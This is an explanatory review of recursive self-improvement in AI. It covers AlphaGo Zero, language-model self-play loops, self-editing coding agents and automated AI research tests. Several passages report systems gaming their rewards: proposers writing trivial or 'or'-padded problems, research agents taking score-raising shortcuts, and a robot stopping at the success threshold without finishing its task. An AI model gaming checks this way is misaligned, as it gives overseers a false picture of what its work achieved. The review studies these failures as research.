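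But the gains became harder to obtain. AlphaZero took four hours to get from random chess to Stockfish's level. After five more hours, it scored 64% against Stockfish, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. This comparison is rough, because the many draws in chess compress the scale and the final match allowed more time per move. Still, it resembles the shrinking gains of laboratory C in the earlier example. Games also have a ceiling, perfect play, which AlphaZero's method may not reach. In Connect Four, where the perfect moves are known, a program of this type played strongly but not perfectly.

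People supplied AlphaGo Zero's goal, the rules of the game, the search procedure, the loss function and the network's design. When Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of self-play games, replacing the older type of network with a newer one added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in a single network added roughly another 600. Together, the two changes added about as many points as separated AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero had no way to make either change itself.

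The third question hides an ambiguity, because a better player is not necessarily a better learner. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots and other embodied systems, separates the two with a simple notation. *J* measures performance, *L* is a learner, and *P*(*L*₀) is what a training procedure *P* produces from a standard starting learner within a fixed budget:

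- **Behaviour improves if *J*(*L*′) > *J*(*L*).**
- **The procedure improves if *J*(*P*′(*L*₀)) > *J*(*P*(*L*₀)).**

AlphaGo Zero clearly passes the first test but fails the second, because *P* never changed. If its developers had reset the network to random weights and deleted the games, the second run would have taken about as long as the first. If they had kept the games, a fresh network could probably have learned from them much faster. The paper distinguishes this sort of benefit, which comes from something the system made and kept, from an improvement in the procedure. It sets two further tests for recursion: whether knowledge from earlier repairs makes the improver better at handling new failures, and whether an improved improver is better at improving itself.

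One can reasonably argue that self-play is recursive self-improvement (RSI). The network guides the search, and the search produces the moves that train the next network, so part of what produces the improvement gets better in every round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of similar work, allows that recursion can occur within one component of an improver, but it also says that updating values under an unchanged procedure merely carries out that procedure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) can also be read either way. It defines RSI by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement, and contrasts this with repeated updates under a fixed rule. In self-play, the training data changes but the rule for learning from it does not.

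| Definition of RSI | Does AlphaGo Zero meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Yes | It improves using data it generated |
| *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* | Yes, on a plain reading | It keeps each update and uses the new network for further improvement |
| Chen and colleagues, open-ended RSI | No | The rules of Go are a fixed external evaluator |
| Liu and colleagues | No | The mechanism of improvement stays the same |
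| Pu and colleagues | No | Nothing revises the procedure for changing how it learns |
| Favaro and Clark | No | People designed its successor, AlphaZero |

Self-play in games is therefore an early instance of RSI only under the broader definitions. It shows that a system can reach superhuman skill from scratch by training on data it generates itself, given a reliable external check, but it provides no evidence that a system can improve how it learns.

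### Programs that discover how to learn

AlphaGo Zero's developers took a small step in that direction. Before the 40-day run, they used the network from the three-day run to choose better search settings. The network from one run thus helped improve the procedure for the next, although people arranged this and a separate optimisation method found the settings.

Other researchers have automated the discovery of the learning rule itself. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines how an agent's experience changes its weights, and people had developed the standard rules over many years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a system that discovers a complete rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions, by interacting with a set of training environments. The system found its own alternative to value functions,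 which estimate future reward, as AlphaGo Zero's *v* does. It also found a form of bootstrapping, in which an agent learns from its own later predictions. The system discovered the rule using only toy environments, but agents that learned with the rule achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games.

This comes closer to RSI than AlphaGo Zero does, because the learning rule is part of *P*. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models propose new learning rules, and the better ones become the basis for further proposals. Every candidate rule trains a network of the same size with the same optimiser, the component that applies each adjustment to the weights, so any difference in performance between old and new rules should come from the rules themselves.

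The same controls limit what the system can change. People fixed the network and the optimiser, and the new rules train small networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, not the language model that proposes the rules. A better rule therefore does not make that model better at finding the next one. The 2020 system also relied on a discovery method that people had designed. Both systems are therefore closer to meta-learning, which Pu and colleagues do not count as RSI. Researchers also know fairly little about which discovery methods work best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a severe lack of comparisons between them.

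The process would be recursive only if a discovered rule were used to train the system that searches for rules, and the retrained system then found better rules than the old one could on the same budget. Success on small tasks does not establish that this would happen, because a learning rule that works on pole-balancing might be no use for training a language model.

### Fast progress where checking is cheap

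Games suit self-play because a computer can generate experience and check it quickly. Even two players moving at random will finish a game of Go, and the rules always determine the winner, so a system can learn from the start. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts such environments, where an AI can make potentially billions of attempts, with real-world tasks. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had been a day-long experiment, running them a thousand at a time would have taken about 120 years.

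Winning is also the whole aim of the game, so the check measures exactly what the developers want. In most other work, the check is only a stand-in for the aim. Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of its own work. Across the papers they survey, stronger self-improvement goes with stronger checks.

In self-play, a better Go player produces better games for training the next player, and an AI that is better at AI research could likewise produce a better researcher. But only some AI research is as easy to check as a game, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with speeding up programs than with designing architectures. The results from games therefore suggest that AI will become superhuman at the easily checked parts of research while people still do much of the rest.

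When results are easy to check, AI may also spend very little time near human level. AlphaGo Zero took a day and a half to go from playing random moves to beating the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A company that tested it weekly, starting before training, would have seen no stage between complete beginner and superhuman player.

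## Self-play and self-training in language models

The rules of Go determine who has won, but most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rules for judging the answer. Researchers have nevertheless tried to train language models on problems and answers that the models write themselves. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, scores usually rose for a few rounds, levelled off, and then often fell. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six such methods for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and all six followed this pattern.

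### From human answers to self-grading

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, a language model competes with its own previous version, as in self-play in games. In each round, the previous version answers a set of prompts that humans have already answered, and the new version is trained to tell the two sets of answers apart and to favour the human ones. Once the two sets are indistinguishable, the model has nothing left to learn, so the human answers provide an external check but also limit how good the model can become. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SPIN raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 45.3.

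Self-rewarding language models, also from 2024, write several answers to a prompt, score those answers themselves, and then train to produce more answers like the ones they scored highly. As a model improves, it may also get better at judging answers, so the standard can rise too. But any mistakes it makes in scoring become part of its training.

AI judges make many such mistakes. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average, each model preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time. A written scoring rubric raised this to between 64% and 84%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The paper also found that most self-play studies focus on areas such as code and maths, where a computer can check the answers.

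### One round of Absolute Zero

In proposer–solver training, a model learns both to write problems and to solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model in both roles, and every problem is about a short Python program. The only human-written training task is one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

A typical round works like this:

1. **Propose.** The model sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. The program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3, 4].
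2. **Check the task.** Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output, here 20, becomes the correct answer.
3. **Solve.** The model now has to work out a missing part of the task. It might predict the output, find an input that produces 20, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. **Check the answer.** Python tests the solution. If the task was to find an input, [4, 2] is as good as the original list because it also produces 20. A program has to work on examples that the solver has not seen.
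5. **Reward both roles.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, so a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. A task that the solver always or never gets right earns the proposer nothing.
6. **Train.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The model never needs to know the answer to its own problem, because Python calculates it. But running a program cannot show whether the task is worth learning from. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer in Absolute Zero tended to write trivial programs that returned their input unchanged.

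Zhao and colleagues measured the results on code and maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger Qwen models kept improving. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems. Most of its gain was in maths, where its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had trained only on code.

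### Replacing the interpreter with a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the code interpreter. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's main reward is:

**reward = 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|**

The reward for a question is 1 when half of the solver's answers agree and 0.2 when 90% agree. The system also penalises near-duplicate questions. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning had risen by 3.8 points. But nothing outside the model checks the answers, so if the solver usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces it.

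*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the majority vote but let the solver run Python while working on a problem. It also rewarded the proposer for questions that made the solver use Python, and gave less weight to answers on which the votes were divided. Python can correct the solver's calculations, but the majority still determines which answer earns the reward.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Maths average |
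|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 |
| Before training, with Python | 53.2 |
| Agent0, round 1 | 55.1 |
| Agent0, round 2 | 56.5 |
| Agent0, round 3 | 58.2 |

Xia and colleagues describe this as an 18% improvement, but 4 of the 9 points came from giving the untrained model access to Python. In the same comparison, R-Zero scored 54.7, while Absolute Zero scored 52.6, slightly below the untrained model with Python. Absolute Zero did better than that model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, scoring 62.5 to its 54.8.

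Three rounds are too few to show whether progress will continue. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer–solver method to agents that answer questions by searching, which gives them facts from outside the model. Liu, Qi and colleagues report that both R-Zero and Dr. Zero peaked early and then declined.

### What goes wrong in longer runs

Wang and colleagues tested R-Zero on the same 500 maths problems at several points during its 15 rounds, sampling eight solutions to each problem:

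| Round | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After round 4, the model solved fewer problems and found fewer ways to solve each one. This loss of diversity is typical of model collapse in models trained on their own output, because a rare solution may not appear in one round's sample, leaving the next version no example to learn from. Training the model only to imitate its own output would leave its expected accuracy unchanged, but R-Zero's vote also pushes the model towards its most common answer, so accuracy can fall on questions where that answer is wrong.

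Yu and colleagues show a similar limit for another method, in which a model trains on answers it labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered it.

The proposer can also learn to earn its reward without writing useful problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a much longer experiment in formal mathematics. The goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote a simpler related problem. It earned a reward if the solver could prove the new problem on some attempts but not all.

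Eventually, more than 80% of the proposer's problems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, so the solver may learn little from such a problem even if it is complicated. The proposer produced far more problems that the solver could train on, but they did not help the solver prove more of the target theorems.

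Bailey and colleagues addressed this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each new problem for clarity and relevance to its target. The scoring kept the problems close to the targets in length and form. With the Guide, the projected share of theorems the system would eventually prove rose only modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

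They also tried simpler designs. Without access to the unsolved theorems, the proposer drifted towards problems that were hard but useless for proving them, and the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer prevented drift, but the solver soon learned all it could from the proposer's problems. With one common training method, the solver became so predictable that it either always or never solved a given problem. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

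### Which problems enter the training data

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that preventing collapse depends more on which problems the system admits to training than on the design of the reward, which many researchers have tried to improve. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs that it had written. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The model's reward for predicting depended either on the true output or on agreement among its own 16 answers.

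They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

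Even a solver rewarded only for giving consistent answers kept improving when the filter was on. Without the filter, it could earn the full reward by repeating any answer, right or wrong.

Rewarding the true output did not prevent collapse in Python, because the proposer began to write programs whose output could change between runs and so had no single right answer. In the small language, where this could not happen, the solver stayed near its starting level. Rewarding the true output therefore helps only if each problem has a definite answer. The filter is an external check because it runs the program, so the successful runs with an agreement reward were not fully closed loops.

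When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, collapse happened faster if the proposer could see the true outputs. The researchers think this was because the proposer wrote well-structured problems, which let the solver settle more quickly on a shared answer, whether or not it was right.

They then let the filter admit some of the programs it should have rejected. When it admitted 5% of them, accuracy barely changed, but the solver's agreement with itself had already begun to diverge from its accuracy on the training problems. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. An average that included other tasks was still slightly above its starting level at that point, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

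The model eventually stopped improving, even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training data. In the run that rewarded true outputs, the model learned from new problems for about 160 steps, then improved more slowly by reusing old ones, and stopped improving after about 440 steps.

### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues look for a warning that a loop is about to run out of useful material. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, and then measure how well it predicts those from the next:

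**learnable information gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round**

A high loss means that the small model finds the text hard to predict. If it has learned the previous round's distribution exactly, the gain equals:

**D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)**

The first term measures how far the new data differs from the old, and the other two measure the change in variety. The gain can therefore fall to zero either because the new round repeats the old one or because a loss of variety cancels out whatever is new.

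In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below this threshold raised the methods' average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of what perfect timing would have achieved.

But the measure detects novelty without checking correctness, so a model that began to produce unfamiliar nonsense could score well. When Wang and colleagues choose outside problems to add after stopping, they select ones that are not only new but also similar to those the model gets wrong. Adding these problems to their full method raised the maths average by a further 2.1 points.

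Liu, Qi and colleagues use a different measure, which estimates how much reusable structure a model of limited size can learn from the data. Like Zenil and colleagues, they accept that a closed loop creates no new information but argue that it can make existing information easier to use. In self-play, this is possible because a problem can be much easier to write than to solve.

In their small experiment, based on Absolute Zero, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round rather than rising steadily. They recommend increasing the model's capacity as training continues and having it look for outside information that suits its current level. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that not everything a model can learn from the data will help with the task.

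### Existing ability or new ability

Self-play might add new ability, or it might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. The quick gains in Absolute Zero partly support the second possibility. Training on code raised the coding model's maths average by 15.2 points. The model had started 3.6 points below a general-purpose model of the same size, and after the same training the two scored about the same. Neither model trained on maths problems during self-play, so much of the knowledge must have been there already. The smaller gain for Llama also suggests that the starting model matters a lot.

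Giving the original model many attempts is one way to test whether self-play adds new ability or only makes existing solutions more likely. In the second case, self-play should raise the success rate on one attempt much more than the chance of succeeding at least once in many. Between rounds 2 and 4 of the R-Zero run, the two rates rose by similar amounts, 1.4 and 1.6 points. This is slight evidence of new ability, but the differences are small and both rates later fell.

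The Lean experiment provides better evidence. The system with the Guide proved more theorems than the original model did with repeated attempts alone. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. That comparison favours self-play, because it includes only theorems the other method failed to prove and self-play generated twice as many proofs. The selection does not affect results on the full set, where self-play's projected final success rate was 7% higher.

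After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model. The comparison was uneven, because the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem and the smaller one had more than a thousand, with training in between. Overall, the results suggest that short runs mostly draw out abilities a model already has, and that long runs with a reliable checker can extend what it can solve.

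### How far these loops are recursive

The model writes the problems and the solutions, and in R-Zero it also labels the answers, but a fixed algorithm converts the results into new weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts this as self-improvement as long as the loop runs automatically and each round builds on earlier ones, even if the loop uses outside checkers or teacher models.

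The changes last because they are in the weights, although later rounds can undo the benefit, as they did in R-Zero.

There is also some evidence that one improvement helps with the next. When Xia and colleagues left Agent0's proposer untrained, the maths average was 46.8 instead of 58.2. Bailey and colleagues found that a proposer that kept learning led to more proofs than a frozen one. These comparisons show that a better proposer can make the solver's training more effective. But Agent0's gains did not accelerate. It gained 1.9 points over the untrained model with Python in the first round, another 1.4 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

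A proposer that learns which problems to set changes more of the learning process than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero played against an improving opponent, but no part of the system learned to choose training tasks. To meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, a system would also have to revise the procedure by which its proposer learns, but in these experiments people fixed that procedure in advance.

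People also supplied the reward formulas, the filters, and the starting models, which had already learned from large amounts of human text. For the Lean experiment, they chose the theorems and wrote the Guide's instructions too. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the problems the proposer was generating, identified their flaws, and revised the instructions so that the Guide would give such problems lower scores.

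## Experiments in which AI rewrites its own software or does AI research

In the self-play experiments, models trained on their own problems and answers, but people set the training procedure. Other researchers have let an AI change part of the AI development process itself. In most of these experiments, the AI changes the harness, the software around a model, because an agent can edit and retest it within hours.

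### Programs that edit their own code

An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, which used a language model to improve other programs and its own code. It evaluated each new version of itself by the solutions that version produced. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews its results along with those of more than a hundred other experiments. The rewritten program was a better improver than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models.

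*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The system is named after the original Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs to judge changes to its code. It starts with a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The main test is SWE-bench, which gives the agent real bug reports from open-source projects and checks its code changes with hidden tests.

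One generation works like this:

1. **Select.** The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
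3. **Modify.** The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% and ranks among the best two agents so far, it attempts another 140.
5. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The selection rule gives each agent this weight:

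**weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working children)**

Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four working children, another that scores 40% and has none, and the starting agent, which scores 20% and has one. Their chances of selection are about 25%, 68% and 6%. The system therefore mostly selects good agents that it has not yet explored, but it can return to a poor one. This was useful, since the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents.

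The agents made fairly ordinary improvements to themselves. They learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it, and try again if their first attempt had changed only the test files. Later versions made several attempts and used another model to choose the best.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 generations and compared it with simpler versions. Their second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in several languages.

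| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, selected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| System always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| System keeps only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The underlying models did not change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the coding in the SWE-bench experiment, so the rise from 20% to 50% came from changes to the harness around it. Leading models now score near the maximum on SWE-bench, so the comparisons between versions matter more than the scores themselves.

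Scores were 10 or 11 percentage points higher when improved agents made the next edits than when the starting agent made every edit. This is some evidence of recursion, but one SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 with the starting agent as a fixed editor. A fixed editor with twice the budget might have closed some of the gap.

The Polyglot score of 38% is also inflated, because it comes from the same 50 exercises that the system used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The gain seems repeatable, since three runs averaged 40.7% on the selected exercises, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

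The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best SWE-bench harness, the model's score rose from 19% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot harness, which the system had developed while OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises, raised the same Claude model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the system's discoveries may have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

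### Successors that edit more of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive, its selection rule or the step that proposed improvements. It also relied on the assumption that as an agent gets better at its tasks, it gets better at modifying itself, which is plausible for coding but not for most other work.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program, and let the system rewrite both. It matched the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains in coding and did better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Some of its edits improved the editing process, for example by adding a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. An editing part developed on the paper and robot tasks also helped with a new task, grading mathematical solutions. People still set the model, the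 evaluation and, in the main experiments, the selection rule. The researchers write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, changes how the system chooses parent agents. It estimates how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that scores well may still produce poor descendants.

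Later systems have also fitted themselves to their test tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy on the 60 Polyglot exercises that guided its search from 50.8% to 93.2%. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the resulting harness gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks not used in the search. In the same study, a harness produced by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of those benchmarks.

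### A research agent rewritten for eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* presents AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which an outer agent rewrites an inner agent that does AI research. The inner agent writes and tests code for tasks such as training a model, on a fixed budget. The outer agent keeps a new version if its average score is higher on data that the inner agent cannot see.

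During an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these, improving a weather-forecasting model, was unlike any task in the run.

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program and reread its whole history at most steps. The final agent kept several approaches going and read a short summary instead, so its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter and it could take more steps. Some of the new code was useless. For example, one added rule for choosing the final solution never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

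The final agent also cheated less. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, it found shortcuts that raised its measured score without a matching real benefit in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the staff's agent. The selection score did not include this behaviour.

However, the outer agent, which Weco's staff had built, stayed the same throughout the run. AIDE² improved a research agent but did not use the improved agent to make the next rewrite. To test whether that would help, the researchers used an agent from about halfway through the run to do the rewriting and compared it with the staff's agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the agent from the run and 0.782 for the staff's agent, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

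### AI that speeds up AI training

Besides improving the harness around an existing model, AI can improve the programs that train new ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent from 2025, keeps a population of programs, uses language models to rewrite them, and selects among them by measured performance. Its uses include improving kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

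When AI speeds up the code used to train its successor, it creates a real but weak feedback loop, because Amdahl's law limits the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a kernel accounts for 10% of a training run and a new version is 25% faster, the whole run becomes only 2% shorter. The savings can help train the next model, which may find more, but people largely design the search procedure.

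In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new Claude model, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

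The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52, which depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against treating that figure as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have already removed much of the inefficiency. The test also has a definite goal and a quick, reliable way to check results, as Go did when AlphaGo Zero improved so fast. On such work, Claude went from slightly below the human reference point to far above it in 11 months.

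An informal demonstration by Conitzer in 2026 covered more of the process. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its current environment, and it did so from that single prompt, without detailed instructions. When he asked for a better version, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, unsurprisingly given how little computing power the AI had. The demonstration shows that an AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that it can find ideas good enough to build a model better than itself.

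### Agents that choose their own experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents did more open-ended research. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This AI safety problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

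**gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)**

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean reaching 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean reaching 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

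The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the two sides did not have equal time, though the agents cost only $22.50 an hour. The more serious limitation is that the agents' method worked extremely well in the test setting, where they could score each attempt, but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An AI company needs methods that work on the models it releases. This limitation also matters to the dispute over experiment compute, because research on small models can replace large experiments only if its findings hold for large models.

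Anthropic tested research judgement separately, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the tested model's step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

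The human choices were easy to beat, because each was a known mistake. To check the judge for bias towards Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge was evidently not just favouring Claude, but the models also chose much worse than the researchers at these moments.

The best model wins 64% of comparisons after a poor human choice and 20% after a good one, so it would win more than half overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

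### Testing the product or the process

Most of these experiments produce a better agent or a faster program, which does not show that the process of improvement has itself improved. To find out how often researchers test for this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers on recursive self-improvement up to 17 October 2026 and found 114 with a qualifying experiment. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

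| What the researchers reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Some test of the product beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| At least two tested runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 |
| Among those claiming a better improver, a comparison of old and new improvers from the same start on the same budget | 4 of 26 |

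The true figures are probably somewhat lower. A language model first classified the studies, and people who checked a random sample often changed its classifications. In that sample, 45% of the self-described RSI studies used fresh test tasks, compared with 60% in the full set, and 14% tested repeated runs, compared with 22%.

Testing on fresh tasks matters because a loop can appear to improve by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that if a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, and accepts each one whose noisy score beats the record so far, it will accept about four on average and its recorded score will rise. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 in its main run and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore no evidence that AIDE² improved, for which the outside benchmarks are much better evidence.

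A self-improvement loop can also learn to pass a faulty test. In one robotics experiment, the system accepted new skills over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its target task. The test counted a reach as successful once the arm came within a set distance of the object, so the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

### Swapping the improver

Growing gains do not prove that the improver is getting better, because some agents are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver would add 10 points to agent A and 80 points to agent B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one will seem eight times as good, even though the two are equally good. In an ordinary run, the agent and the improver change together, so more data from the same run cannot separate their effects.

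The paired comparison needed to answer the third of the four questions can do so. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call it a swap test. The early and later improvers start from identical copies of one system and get the same budget. A sound test also needs new tasks, a grader that does not make the same errors as the one used during development, and enough repeats to measure how much the results vary.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is weaker because the two versions soon had different agents to work on, though it does show that letting the editor change helped over a whole run. The main transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* has a similar weakness, since the researchers moved the part that does the task along with the part that makes the edits. In a further test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attributed nearly all the benefit to the editing part.

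Four studies passed the audit's strict criterion. In one, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated improver raised an identical copy's score by 7.2. The later improver also did better in two other studies, though one of these found no gain on two benchmarks that ran the agent's code. The fourth study, on the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results. Together, the studies provide some direct evidence that an AI can improve an improver. To show that the effect compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the later improver's advantage kept growing.

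### The four questions applied to these experiments

| Experiment | Does the AI make the change? | Does it last? | Does it make the next change easier? | What do humans still supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, to its own harness | Yes, in the archive | Probably, but at more than twice the cost of a fixed editor | Models, benchmarks, selection rules |
| AIDE² | Yes, to another agent's harness | Yes | Inconclusive | Outer agent, models, tasks, selection rule |
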